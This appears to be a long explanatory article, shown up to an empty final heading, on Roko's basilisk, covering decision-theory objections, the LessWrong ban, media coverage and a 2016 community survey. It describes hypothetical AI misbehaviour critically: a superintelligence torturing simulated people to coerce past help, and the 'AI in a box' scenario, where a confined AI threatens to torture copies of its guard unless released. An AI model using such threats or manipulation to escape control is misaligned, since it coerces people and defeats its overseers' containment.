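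*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue in which the mugger has forgotten his gun and offers Pascal a reward instead. Pascal has 10 livres in his wallet, worth one happy day to him. He agrees that 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, and that there is no upper limit to the value of more days. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. He hands over the wallet because the offer has an expected value of 100 happy days.

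Roko used similar reasoning in 2010. According to RationalWiki, when someone in the original discussion thought that even one in a billion was too high a probability for his AI, he replied that 10^50 lives were at stake, which could outweigh a probability that small. But calling the basilisk a Pascal's mugging does not refute it. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* stresses that the term applies only when the stakes are very high and the probability is very small. Someone who puts the risk at around 1 in 500, as Roko once did, needs reasons to think it is much lower before dismissing it as a mugging, such as that the AI would have no motive to carry out the punishment.

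The basilisk is more plausible than the mugger in that many experts expect a superintelligence, and nobody expects a wizard from outside the universe. But the mugger has at least made a threat. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post argued that this is some evidence he will carry it out, since people do what they say more often than chance would predict. No future AI has made such a threat, and the only evidence that one would is that Roko imagined it.

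### Many possible AIs

The usual reply to Pascal is that there are many possible gods. Yudkowsky's examples include a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. Similarly, one possible AI might punish people who did not help to create it, and another might punish people who did. The second AI might hate having been created, like the computer AM in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", or want to discourage people from giving in to its rivals' blackmail.

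Let p be the chance of an AI that punishes people who don't help, and q the chance of one that punishes people who do. If both punishments are equally bad, Nadia should give only if

(p − q) × L > c

where L is the loss from being punished and c is the cost of giving. With her figures, L is 100,000 poor years and c is 40.

| Chance of an AI that punishes non-helpers (p) | Chance of an AI that punishes helpers (q) | Expected loss if she keeps her money | Expected loss if she gives | Better choice |
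|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 40 | Give |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 140 | Keep |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 100 | 240 | Keep |
| 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 140 | Give |
| 2 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 0.0002 | 40.0001 | Keep |

Most presentations of the basilisk include only the first row. Once q is above zero, only the difference between p and q matters, and nobody can say whether it is positive or negative.

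Wanting to exist doesn't imply punishing anyone for the past, so a worried reader can't conclude that helping is safer just because an AI that wants to exist seems more natural than one that punishes its own creators. It is also unclear what such an AI would want people to do. Money that speeds up one project may help a rival overtake it, or pay for safety research that prevents either from being built. The novelist Charles Stross argued that if a superintelligence emerges from a long series of self-improving programs, people today will have had very little to do with it. He compared blaming them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee what her descendants would do.

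The basilisk is also much more famous than its rivals. Its fame makes it come to mind more easily, but has little effect on which machine engineers will eventually build or what that machine will value, so it is little reason to think the basilisk more likely, as some people worry. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, rely on a similar distinction in what they call the "many muggers" response. Pascal notices the mugger's offer because the mugger is standing in front of him. If there are many equally unlikely rewards for keeping his wallet that he hasn't thought of, he can discount the mugger's offer.

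This reply has a weakness when the stakes are finite. Yudkowsky pointed out that infinite rewards cancel easily because they are all the same size, but finite ones cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. If 3^^^^3 lives are at stake, the slightest mismatch would outweigh everything else. Nadia can't be sure that p and q are equal, but she can say that, as far as she knows, giving is as likely to increase her danger as to reduce it, and that its cost is certain. Another commenter under Yudkowsky's post noted that, for all anyone knows, we live in a simulation and typing "QWERTYUIOP" causes immense suffering outside it. People type it anyway because they have no reason to think that refraining would be safer.

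According to RationalWiki, Roko accepted this reply in 2020, when he compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager and said that the "many gods" objection refutes both. His opinion doesn't settle the matter, but he gave up his version's main advantage over its rivals, which was that a real institute was trying to design such an AI.

Pascal's wager still has defenders. *Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* argues that some people are blameless, or even praiseworthy, for considering only one religion, and accepts that this would let Jews and Muslims wager on their own religions just as Christians do. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* names several other modern defenders, although it calls the many-gods objection extremely effective. Even if considering only one religion is defensible, that would only allow people to keep a commitment they already had, and would not give anyone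 a reason to choose this AI over another.

### Multiplying the premises

The basilisk depends on nine premises. The probability that all of them are true is the product of each premise's probability, given that the earlier ones are true. If each had an even chance, the product would be 1 in 512, but some are much less likely than even. The figures below are rough guesses, meant only to show how the multiplication works.

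| Premise | Guess | Chance that all so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a superintelligence that can do as it likes | 90% | 1 in 1.1 |
| Its values are good but permit torture | 10% | 1 in 11 |
| It would accept a high moral cost to arrive earlier | 50% | 1 in 22 |
| It can accurately reconstruct people from the past | 1% | 1 in 2,200 |
| Those people care about their copies as they do about themselves | 50% | 1 in 4,400 |
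| They can foresee its conduct well enough | 0.1% | 1 in 4.4 million |
| It carries out the punishment | 1% | 1 in 440 million |
| The threat attracts more help than it drives away | 10% | 1 in 4.4 billion |
| This AI is markedly more likely than its opposites | 10% | 1 in 44 billion |

RationalWiki observes that adding conditions to a story makes it more convincing but less probable. Each premise of the basilisk answers an obvious objection, so the argument feels stronger as it goes on. But each added premise could also be false, which makes the argument less likely to be right.

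Anyone can use this method to make a true claim look absurd by dividing it into enough doubtful steps, so the exact result deserves little trust. But doubling every guess below 50 per cent would still give a chance of only about 1 in 700 million.

At odds of 1 in 44 billion, the torture Nadia imagines would have to last about 18 billion years, longer than the universe has existed, before giving became worthwhile. But this does not answer Pascal's mugging, because the premises reduce the probability only by a fixed factor, and she can imagine a punishment of any length, such as a quadrillion years.

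The AI in Roko's version is benevolent, so it counts the suffering of the people it punishes as a harm, and a longer punishment is harder for it to justify. Larger punishments should therefore be less likely. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal similarly says that a promise of 20,000 livres is much less believable than a promise of 100. An AI that didn't care about suffering would not have this reason for restraint, although it would still gain nothing by using its resources on torture.

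### Ways to refuse the mugger

One general solution is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be, which philosophers call bounded utility. If nothing can count as worse than a billion years of being poor, a 1 in 44 billion chance of it is as bad as about eight days of being poor, no matter how long the torture lasts. The drawback is that additional suffering hardly matters once the total is near the limit. Someone with such values might see almost no difference between a disaster that tortures ten billion people and one that tortures twenty billion. It is also hard to set the limit without simply picking one that gives the answer one wanted.

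Another solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, because that was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the next day, and such men do not worry about it. But small risks add up. The chance of dying on one short car journey is well below Buffon's threshold, so a driver who applied it to each journey would never wear a seat belt, even though her risk over a lifetime would be considerable. A threshold could also rule out voting, since one vote hardly ever decides a national election. The EA Forum article compares work on existential risk to voting for this reason. A voter can estimate her chance of deciding the election from polls and past results, but nobody has comparable evidence about the basilisk.

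A third approach is to let the probability fall as fast as the promised reward rises. Hiller and Hasan continue Bostrom's dialogue to test this. Their Pascal says the chance of receiving x days of bliss is 1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)), so the expected reward is always less than a millionth of a day. The mugger then introduces his boss, who has 2^x other people silently promising the same reward, and the expected total again grows without limit. Pascal can keep his money by putting 2^x into his formula, but the mugger complains that this is ad hoc, because Pascal's only reason for the change is to avoid paying.

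Yudkowsky considered treating hypotheses as less likely if they need a lot of computation. This would defeat the mugger's argument, but it would also favour the theory that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, because a backdrop would take much less computation than real galaxies. He found no satisfactory solution and wrote that he would sooner doubt his understanding of rationality than hand over five dollars.

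That is a reasonable position for a frightened reader too. People disagree about why it is wrong to pay the mugger, but the case is famous because paying seems so clearly wrong. Anyone willing to pay could be exploited by any stranger who named a larger number. Nadia can keep her money without knowing which solution is correct, just as people can reject a proof that 1 equals 2 before finding the mistake in it.

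### Could an AI reconstruct someone who has died?

The expected-value argument depends on the punishment happening to the person who is now afraid. If she dies before the AI exists, it would need a very detailed copy of her mind. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and many trillions of connections between them, and memories and character depend on how these are arranged. The arrangement is lost when the brain decays or burns. RationalWiki argues that an AI could recover this information only by reversing entropy, the tendency of ordered things to become disordered.

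Physicists generally think that the basic laws of nature never destroy information. In principle, traces of a dead person's brain still exist in the motions of countless particles. But some of those traces left the Earth as light and heat, and no machine can overtake them. The AI would mostly have to rely on emails, photographs, medical records and other people's memories. Many different minds could have produced the same emails. The AI could invent a person who fits all the records, but it couldn't check whether she matched the original in anything the records leave out.

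An accurate copy of Nadia would show the AI that she would ignore the threat, so threatening her would be useless. A copy too crude to show this would also be too crude to count as Nadia.

Some readers expect a superintelligence within their lifetimes. If they are right, it would not need to reconstruct them, which answers the objection about lost information but not the others, such as the AI's lack of any motive to punish them.

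Accurate copying would also weaken Roko's reason for haste. His AI is supposed to arrive early so that it can save people who would otherwise die. But if it can reconstruct the dead, and if a copy of a person is that person, it can bring those people back too. Ordinary deaths would then no longer be permanent, though delay would still prolong suffering and leave more time for humanity to become extinct.

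### Is the copy you?

Yudkowsky holds that a person is a pattern of information, and that anything running the same pattern is the same person. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* quotes a summary of the basilisk in which, by this reasoning, making a perfect copy of someone's mind is equivalent to bringing them back to life.

There are good arguments for this view. People survive even though their bodies replace much of their material over the years. If surgeons replaced a patient's neurons one at a time with artificial ones that worked identically, it would be hard to say when she ceased to exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine that scans and destroys a traveller's body on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. He concluded that this is about as good as ordinary survival, because what matters is that someone continues the traveller's memories, intentions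 and character.

Opponents point out that if the machine builds the replica without destroying the traveller, the traveller feels nothing when someone pricks the replica's finger. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a related objection in the 1950s. He argued that two brothers could each wake up with all the memories of Guy Fawkes, but they couldn't both be Fawkes, so having the right memories is not enough to make someone the same person. Other philosophers think that a person is a living animal, in which case a computer program could resemble someone but could never be that person.

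This dispute is unlikely to end soon, but the basilisk argument faces a problem whichever side is right. On the pattern view, a copy must have the right pattern, and an AI working from old emails could not ensure that. On the opposing view, torturing the copy would be a terrible wrong, but the reader would not be the one tortured. A person who wants to protect her possible copies also has strong reason to ignore the threat, since an AI that gains nothing by punishing them has no reason to create them.

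### The AI in a box

Armstrong's post "The AI in a box boxes you" (2010) avoids the question of identity. In it, Dave is guarding an AI that can communicate only through a text terminal, and he has refused to release it. The AI says that if he doesn't let it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It adds that it will place every copy in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, and will start the torture only if the copy refuses. Then it asks how certain he is that he is outside the box.

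If there are three million copies of Dave and one original, all with the same experiences, he seems to have only one chance in 3,000,001 of being the original. He has reason to fear the torture even if he doesn't care about his copies, because he is probably one of them. The torture looks almost certain if he refuses, so this is not a case of a tiny chance of something terrible.

But the calculation assumes that the copies exist. The AI has seen only what Dave typed, which is far too little to reproduce his mind, and it may not have the computing power to run millions of people. It also has a strong reason to lie. If Dave is the sort of person who refuses, making the copies would not get the AI released, and he can switch it off. A copy who gives in would not release it either, because only Dave himself can open the real box.

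Readers who fear they are already simulated copies made by the basilisk have even less reason to think so than Dave, who at least has an AI in front of him making the claim.

The same doubt would apply to the AI. RationalWiki notes that the AI could not prove it was not in a simulation itself, run by something more powerful to test whether it would torture people given the chance.

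## What LessWrong did, and how the story spread

Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and the whole discussion under it within four hours. He had first replied angrily, calling Roko an idiot and giving two reasons for removing the post. He said it might give people horrible nightmares, and might give distant superintelligences a motive to blackmail anyone foolish enough to think about them in sufficient detail.

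He also left a notice, which RationalWiki reproduces, saying that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He thought this was reason enough to remove it even if nothing in it was true, "which is hopefully the case". He told users to stop discussing "the banned topic" and warned that he would ban any comments about it.

Roko left the site and deleted everything else he had written there. Other users argued about the ban for months. In December 2010 a user called waitingforgodel threatened to retaliate every time the moderators censored a post. The user planned to email right-wing bloggers, hoping to provoke harmful regulation that would make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely. Unlike the basilisk's threat, this was blackmail by a real person with a clear demand. Yudkowsky followed his own advice not to give in to blackmail.

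People who still wanted to talk about the basilisk did so in riddles. Moderators occasionally went through the site deleting discussion of it, which left pages full of the words "comment deleted". About two and a half years after the deletion, Yudkowsky opened a Reddit thread where anyone could discuss the subject without censorship. By November 2014 the ban had weakened enough that users were joking about the basilisk on LessWrong itself, in a 234-comment thread titled *xkcd on the AI box experiment*. LessWrong formally lifted the ban in October 2015 and put up a page explaining the argument.

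### How outsiders heard about it

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a sarcastic passage about it to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor described an idea so horrible that Yudkowsky had to censor it to protect everyone's sanity, and wrote, "Yes they really do believe that." The editor based the claim only on Yudkowsky's comments, not on a survey or interviews.

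Hardly any other website mentioned the basilisk, so distressed LessWrong readers began emailing RationalWiki's editors for help. The editors responded with a separate article on it, which includes a long section of counterarguments and reassurance. RationalWiki did more than any other website to spread the idea that LessWrong believed in the basilisk, but for several years it was also one of the few places where a frightened reader could find out what was wrong with the argument. RationalWiki also kept a copy of the deleted post, which Singler's scholarly article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* lists in its references.

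A LessWrong user gave the community's view of these events in a reply to *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama?* (2022). According to the reply, RationalWiki concluded that because the post had appeared on LessWrong, all LessWrong users must believe it, and that because Yudkowsky had deleted it, it must be his darkest secret. RationalWiki ranked high in Google's results at the time, so journalists who looked up LessWrong found the story and repeated it. The user mentions that some people call this "citogenesis", a word from the webcomic xkcd for a circular process in which a wiki makes a poorly supported claim, a journalist repeats it, and the wiki's editors then cite the journalist.

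The best-known article is David Auerbach's "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", published in Slate in July 2014. Auerbach described LessWrong users as "freaked out" by the basilisk and stated that at least some of them believed everything the argument requires, but he did not say how many or how he knew.

The reported harm also grew as the story was retold. Roko had reported that one person at the institute had nightmares. Yudkowsky's notice referred to "at least some readers". In Slate, Yudkowsky had said that Roko gave several users nightmares and brought them "to the point of breakdown", and *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* quotes that sentence as evidence about people who fear superintelligent AI in general. Some readers were badly frightened, but someone who reads only the last version could think the whole forum was collapsing.

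In October 2015 Rob Bensinger tried to correct the story in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. He wrote that other users had promptly rejected Roko's main points and that little had come of them. He put much of the blame for the myth on LessWrong's moderators. Because of the ban, users had little chance to explain their views, and outsiders had to reconstruct events from rumours and fragments of the forum's logs.

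### What people believed in 2010

Bensinger had worked for MIRI, so he had an interest in the forum's reputation, but RationalWiki, a hostile source, supports his main claim. Its editors describe the comments under the original post as full of refutations and regret that the deletion removed them.

Not everyone rejected the argument. RationalWiki reports that some commenters complained that reading the post had put them in greater danger. Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of the institute, wrote in 2013 that people were "foolish" not to take the basilisk seriously. Gwern, a long-standing LessWrong user quoted in Wikipedia's article on the basilisk, thought that "only a few" users took it very seriously. That is probably about right, though most outsiders inferred from the ban that the forum as a whole believed the argument.

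Yudkowsky's own view is harder to establish. In his 2010 comment he wrote, "You have to be really clever to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought." He then lamented that people could be clever enough to do that and still foolish enough to publish it. Wikipedia's editors understand him to be calling the basilisk a genuinely dangerous thought, which is the natural reading. Yudkowsky says this reading misrepresents him. In 2014 he said he had never thought Roko was right about an AI based on CEV. He said he had ignored that part as obviously wrong and reacted to the whole class of similar ideas, some of which might be harder to refute.

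His 2010 comment fits this explanation reasonably well. He wrote only that Roko had "potentially" given superintelligences a motive, and he doubted that anyone could think about them in enough detail for it to matter. But he did not tell readers in the comment that he thought Roko's own scenario was wrong. He later admitted that he should have made this "absolutely clear".

Some LessWrong users have accused Eliezer Yudkowsky of changing his story, because he sometimes says he was protecting readers from distress and sometimes that he was worried about real blackmail. The accusation seems unfair, since he gave both reasons in his first comment, though he later put more emphasis on how unlikely the blackmail was.

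Another theory is that Yudkowsky wanted publicity. A reader of Bensinger's article doubted that anyone as clever as Yudkowsky could have failed to foresee the result, and noted that the affair had brought LessWrong a lot of visitors. Bensinger answered that people get angry when they see someone break a rule they care about, and make bad decisions when they are angry and short of time. Another commenter pointed out that the site carried no advertising and that all the publicity was bad.

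### The case for treating the post as dangerous

In 2014, Yudkowsky defended the deletion by arguing that knowing about the basilisk could not do readers any good. If there was even a small chance that some unknown variant could avoid the obvious objections, publishing the idea exposed people to a risk for no benefit. Roko had thought that his version might work, so by his own standards he had put his readers in danger. Yudkowsky compared the situation to Langford's story "BLIT", in which decent people try to remove deadly images from the walls.

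He was applying a general rule about information hazards, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had drafted a catalogue of them before Roko's post (Bostrom, 2009). The published version, *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom calls the genetic sequence of a lethal virus a data hazard. An idea hazard doesn't require such detail. For example, merely knowing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it easier for a capable team to build one.

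Bostrom also describes two hazards that closely resemble the popular version of the basilisk. The first is the "knowing-too-much hazard", in which having information makes someone a target. When Stalin's second wife died, apparently by suicide, officials said the cause was appendicitis, and the people who knew the truth were in grave danger. Two doctors who had refused to sign the false death certificate were later executed. The second is a "commitment hazard". Bostrom points out that a blackmailer can do nothing until the victim learns of the threat, so the victim is safer not knowing.

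Both examples involve someone who already exists and has a reason to act. Stalin's officials had a secret to protect and an ordinary blackmailer expects to be paid, but the basilisk has neither motive.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information. He sets aside harm from false information, partly because many of the ways it can happen are obvious. If Roko's argument is unsound, it is an ordinary false idea that upsets some people, and it falls outside his definition. But Bostrom's concept of an "evocation hazard" is still useful. He observes that a vivid description can set off mental processes that the same facts in dry prose would not. Roko's post was dense and full of jargon, while the forum's founder, Yudkowsky, responded with a much more vivid warning in capital letters. His reaction may therefore have frightened some people more than the argument did.

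The claim that readers had nothing to gain is also questionable. Roko was pointing out what he saw as a flaw in a proposed design for a superintelligence. If he was right, the people working on such designs needed to know. One LessWrong user told Yudkowsky in 2010 that the ban slightly increased the chance that somebody would overlook this flaw when it mattered. Yudkowsky could reply that Roko could easily have written to the designers privately, since he was an intern at the institute.

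### The case against the ban

The basilisk has become a standard example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. The name comes from a 2003 lawsuit in which the singer Barbra Streisand tried to have an aerial photograph of her house removed from a website. Hardly anyone had looked at the photograph before she sued, but hundreds of thousands of people did afterwards. Roko's post was long and technical, and Yudkowsky removed it within hours. Without the ban, LessWrong users would probably have voted it down and forgotten it, as they did with many other strange posts.

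Bostrom warns in his paper that "clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire" because people who notice that someone is hiding an idea infer that it is important. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

But a commenter on Bensinger's article pointed out that the famous cases of censorship are all failures, because nobody hears about it when it works. Reddit moderators can remove a comment without its author knowing, because the author still sees it. The commenter recalled that a program on Reddit's technology forum had deleted every post about the carmaker Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. The basilisk affair is therefore weak evidence that suppression usually fails, but better evidence against shouting at someone in public,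 deleting a discussion that many people have already seen, and leaving a notice saying it was harmful.

Bensinger thought the ban made little sense whether or not the idea was dangerous. If Yudkowsky thought someone might repair Roko's argument, he should not have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in a public thread. If he didn't think so, or changed his mind on reflection, keeping the ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real hazards.

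The ban probably did the most harm to the people it was supposed to protect. The discussions that moderators deleted were largely counterarguments, so a worried reader could still learn that a forbidden idea existed and had injured people, but could not easily learn why most users thought it was wrong. Bostrom notes that when the danger comes from knowing only part of something, the best response may be to provide more information. He also thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it.

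Users also had to take the reasons for the ban largely on trust. One argued that Yudkowsky had been right about so many other things that people should believe him on the one subject where explaining his reasons would do harm if he was right. Others were unconvinced and listed brilliant scientists who had held strange beliefs. They said that experts are especially prone to overconfidence just outside their own field. The user who worried about overlooking the flaw in CEV also told Yudkowsky that the censorship made research on safe AI "look like a joke". This was a considerable drawback, because very few academics took that research seriously at the time.

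Yudkowsky eventually agreed with much of this. He wrote that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko, and he called removing the post "a huge mistake". He regretted how he had acted but still defended his motive, which was that decent people do not spread ideas that might hurt others and can't help them. He had been surprised and indignant at the time, and had no idea that the affair would become famous.

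His critics on LessWrong thought he was slow to learn from it. In 2014 he banned people from a LessWrong Facebook group without warning, including several who had discussed the Slate article. He explained that he had been removing everyone who made stupid comments, not only people who mocked the basilisk. One banned member replied that they had spent months wondering what they had done wrong.

### A running joke

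Most people who have heard of the basilisk since 2014 have encountered it as a joke. On 21 November 2014, Randall Munroe's webcomic xkcd published a strip about an AI that wants to stay in its box. In the hover text, Munroe promises to build a superintelligence that will forever torment everyone who failed to make fun of people who worry about the basilisk. The joke is a version of the many-gods objection, since an AI with that policy is about as likely as Roko's.

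Yudkowsky responded on Reddit with a long comment criticising RationalWiki, which the comic had not mentioned. Moderators deleted the comment for breaking their rule about being nice, and later restored an edited version. On LessWrong, one user suggested selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI. Another thought it more appropriate to give one to everybody who did not donate. Somebody else proposed selling empty boxes labelled "Don't look!"

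During this, a user asked whether it would be enough protection to refuse to give in to the basilisk simply because Yudkowsky advised it. It isn't clear whether the question was serious, but another user answered seriously that if Yudkowsky was right, there was no basilisk to guard against. A few years earlier, moderators might well have deleted both the question and the answer.

The musician Grimes put a character named "Rococo Basilisk" in her 2015 video for "Flesh Without Blood". Grimes described her as doomed to eternal torture by an AI, but also "kind of like Marie Antoinette". In 2018 Elon Musk thought of the same pun on rococo, the ornate eighteenth-century style, looked it up online and found that Grimes had used it three years earlier. According to The Conversation, he wrote to her on Twitter about her music, she replied, and they began a relationship. Later that year she released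 "We Appreciate Power", a song also inspired by the basilisk.

In April 2018 the idea appeared in *Silicon Valley*, HBO's comedy about technology companies. The programmer Gilfoyle agrees to work on an AI because, if such machines are bound to take over, "our digital overlords will punish those of us who did not help". Andrew Hickey, a former LessWrong user, wrote a murder mystery called *The Basilisk Murders* (2017), and the webcomic *Questionable Content* has a character called Roko Basilisk.

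In July 2026 Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump administration on AI policy, mentioned that he had talked about the basilisk in the White House. Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) had reported in June that he would step down at the end of that month, so he was probably no longer an official when he made the remark. It shows that at least one person helping to write American AI policy was familiar with the idea, but not that anyone there was afraid of it or that it influenced any decision.

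The old ban still helps attract readers to the story. IFLScience called the basilisk a "banned thought experiment you might regret reading about" in the web address of a 2025 article, though LessWrong had lifted the ban ten years earlier.

### A weapon against the rationalists

Critics of the rationalist community, meaning LessWrong's users and the wider movement around them, often cite the basilisk as evidence of what is wrong with the community. Some critics are fairly gentle. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), for example, says it is unclear how seriously LessWrong took the idea, and uses the basilisk as an amusing way to introduce four premises that hardly anyone outside the community had heard of.

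RationalWiki's editors make a stronger criticism. They accept that neither Yudkowsky nor LessWrong endorses the basilisk, but argue that both endorse nearly all the premises that lead to it. It is fair to question a set of beliefs because it leads to an absurd conclusion, and Roko did much the same when he objected to CEV. But "nearly all" leaves out the most important premise, that the AI would carry out the punishment. Yudkowsky has always rejected that premise for a benevolent AI.

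*I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* acknowledges that some people who fear AI do not believe any version of the basilisk, but treats the story as a sign of the enormous powers that rationalists attribute to superintelligence. Rationalists do expect it to be extremely powerful, but a person can think a future AI might be able to do almost anything without thinking it would want to torture people for failing to donate.

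In Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), Albert Burneko connects the basilisk to the AI companies. He was responding to two researchers who had posted that AI might kill everyone within a decade. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic, but Burneko complains that most people in the industry who make such predictions keep building the technology. He thinks they want the public to accept AI as inevitable, so that people argue about how to develop it rather than whether to. He calls this "the basic trick of Roko's Basilisk", because it presents a future people could still refuse as one they must prepare to obey.

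This describes Gilfoyle's reasoning and most popular versions well. It does not fit Roko, who thought people could and should decide not to build the AI he described. The two researchers were afraid of extinction, not the basilisk, and a person can share that fear while rejecting every step of Roko's argument.

Some of the criticism comes from inside the community. Anna Salamon directs the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches the kind of reasoning that LessWrong promotes. Wikipedia's article quotes her discussing the Zizians, a small breakaway group whose members have faced charges over several killings. She said that the belief that AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody is already "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". She was concerned about this outlook, which predates Roko's post and does not depend on it.

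The community usually replies that critics blame a whole movement for one post that most of its members rejected. Bensinger illustrated this with an imaginary blogger named Bob. Accusing Bob of using a bad philosophical argument to extort money is serious, he argued, but complaining that somebody once posted a bad argument on Bob's blog is trivial. Bensinger also objected to the mocking tone of many articles, because it could leave readers thinking that only forum hobbyists care about problems like Newcomb's, which philosophers have debated in academic journals for decades.

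### What the lack of panic shows

Millions of people must have come across the basilisk in some form by now, and there has been no visible panic. If reading about it usually caused lasting terror, doctors, teachers and journalists would have noticed. Most people who hear of it are therefore probably not seriously affected.

But many of those people have heard only the name or a joke. Someone can watch Grimes's video without thinking about acausal blackmail, so her calm is little evidence of how she would react to the full argument. Most of LessWrong's users in 2010 also rejected the argument, and they are a better test because they understood it and many already accepted some of its unusual premises.

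Severe distress could also be real but too rare to notice. If five million people have read a reasonably full account and it badly frightened one in 10,000 of them, that would be 500 people over 16 years, or about 30 a year. Most of them would have had no reason to tell a journalist. Frightened people may also be embarrassed to admit that an internet thought experiment keeps them awake. Anyone who believes the popular version has another reason to keep quiet, because explaining the fear to a friend would seem to put the friend in danger too. It would not, since the AI has no more reason to punish the friend than anyone else.

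## What the 2016 survey found

People might admit on an anonymous form that an internet thought experiment frightened them, even if they would never tell a journalist. The LessWrong user ingres (2016) collected 3,083 responses to a survey of the "LessWrong diaspora", meaning the site's users and the many people who had drifted away to related blogs and groups. According to the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, the survey ran from 24 March to 1 May 2016. It included a whole section on the basilisk because the organiser thought that one or two questions would only encourage speculation about what the answers meant.

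These are the best figures anyone has on how common the fear is, but they describe an unusual group of volunteers.

### How many people agreed with the argument

Of the 2,077 people who answered the first basilisk question, 1,521 (73.2 per cent) knew what the thought experiment was, 158 had only heard of it, and 398 had not heard of it. About a thousand respondents left the question blank. Most of them had probably stopped filling in the form by then, since only eight answered the question straight after the basilisk section.

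When asked where they had read the argument, 323 people chose Roko's post and 314 chose RationalWiki. Yudkowsky deleted the post within four hours, so many of the 323 had presumably read a copy. Only 71 people had learned of the basilisk from a news article, so the survey provides little evidence about people who know only the popular version.

The next question was whether Roko's argument is correct. Of 1,469 people, 1,055 (71.8 per cent) said no and 75 (5.1 per cent) said yes. The other 339 (23.1 per cent) said that the argument is correct but its conclusions don't apply "for other reasons".

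The organiser had expected at most a couple of per cent to say yes, and called the result the biggest surprise of the survey. But it is hard to know what these people were agreeing with. Someone who thought Roko had found a real flaw in CEV could say yes without feeling threatened. The qualified yes is even vaguer. It would suit someone who accepts that an AI could have a reason to punish people but thinks no human can predict an AI well enough for this to matter, which is close to Yudkowsky's position.

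### Jokers and careless answers

A small share of people will say yes to almost anything in a survey, which makes rare beliefs very hard to measure. The blogger Scott Alexander named this effect "Lizardman's constant" in 2013, after a poll in which 4 per cent of Americans agreed that shape-shifting lizard people control the world. During the pandemic, a survey seemed to show that some Americans were drinking bleach to protect themselves from COVID-19, but Litman and colleagues (2020) traced most of these reports to careless or joking respondents.

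The 5.1 per cent result is only just above Alexander's 4 per cent. An absurd question alongside the basilisk ones would have been the obvious check, and the organiser regretted not asking whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus.

Elsewhere in the survey, ingres included an invented blog, story and community to catch people who claimed to know everything. Of 1,705 people, 36 (about 2 per cent) said they read the imaginary blog at least "rarely", and 16 of 1,702 said they had read at least part of the imaginary story. If 2 per cent of respondents also answered yes to the basilisk question out of carelessness or mischief, they would account for about 30 of the 75 yes answers. The comparison is rough because an honest person can mistake one blog for another. But eight of the 75 had also said they didn't know what the basilisk was, so some of the yes answers were certainly worthless.

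Later surveys of the same community suggest that few of its members will agree with anything they are asked. In *2022 Survey Results*, 163 people estimated the chance that lizard people control the world. The average estimate was 0.3 per cent and none was above 7 per cent. The next year's survey included the Obama question, and two of 513 people thought it practically certain that he was a hippopotamus. These surveys were much smaller and may have attracted more conscientious people, but they make it unlikely that jokers account for all 75.

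Some people may also have hidden their agreement. Years earlier, when users discussed polling the forum about the ban, one objected that people would be tempted to give whatever answer showed they were not in a cult. Someone who believed the argument could have answered no in the 2016 survey, or claimed never to have heard of the basilisk. The organiser doubted that many did this, because they had met plenty of LessWrong users and none had seemed likely to call the argument correct.

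The true share of believers in this group was probably a few per cent, more than the handful some users had guessed.

### Why some people thought such arguments dangerous

The survey also asked whether "Basilisk-like thought experiments" are dangerous. A small majority, 809 people (53.4 per cent), said they are not. The most common worry, chosen by 253 people (16.7 per cent), was that these arguments make everybody involved look foolish. Another 194 (12.8 per cent) chose other social reasons, such as that a cult might use them. Only 63 people (4.2 per cent) chose decision theory alone, meaning that such an argument might really expose someone to blackmail by an AI. Another 136 (9 per cent) chose both decision theory and social reasons, and 54 had some other reason.

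The organiser observed that the 4.2 per cent who saw a purely theoretical danger "lines up with" the 5.1 per cent who thought the basilisk correct, but the two groups were mostly different people. Only 20 of the 75 people who thought it correct chose decision theory alone and 16 chose both reasons, so more than half saw no theoretical danger in it. Perhaps they had Roko's complaint about CEV in mind, or had not thought about the argument for long.

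In the survey, 199 people saw a theoretical danger, and at least 163 of them had not answered a plain yes about the basilisk itself. They may have worried, as Yudkowsky did, that somebody would find a better version. Nobody has, and any new version would still need a reason why the AI wouldn't bluff.

Write-in complaints elsewhere in the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* also concerned the forum's reputation. One respondent calls the basilisk "silly and mildly off-putting". Another complains that everyone was so focused on how ridiculous it was that they ignored more plausible ideas about acausal trade.

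### How many people worried, and for how long

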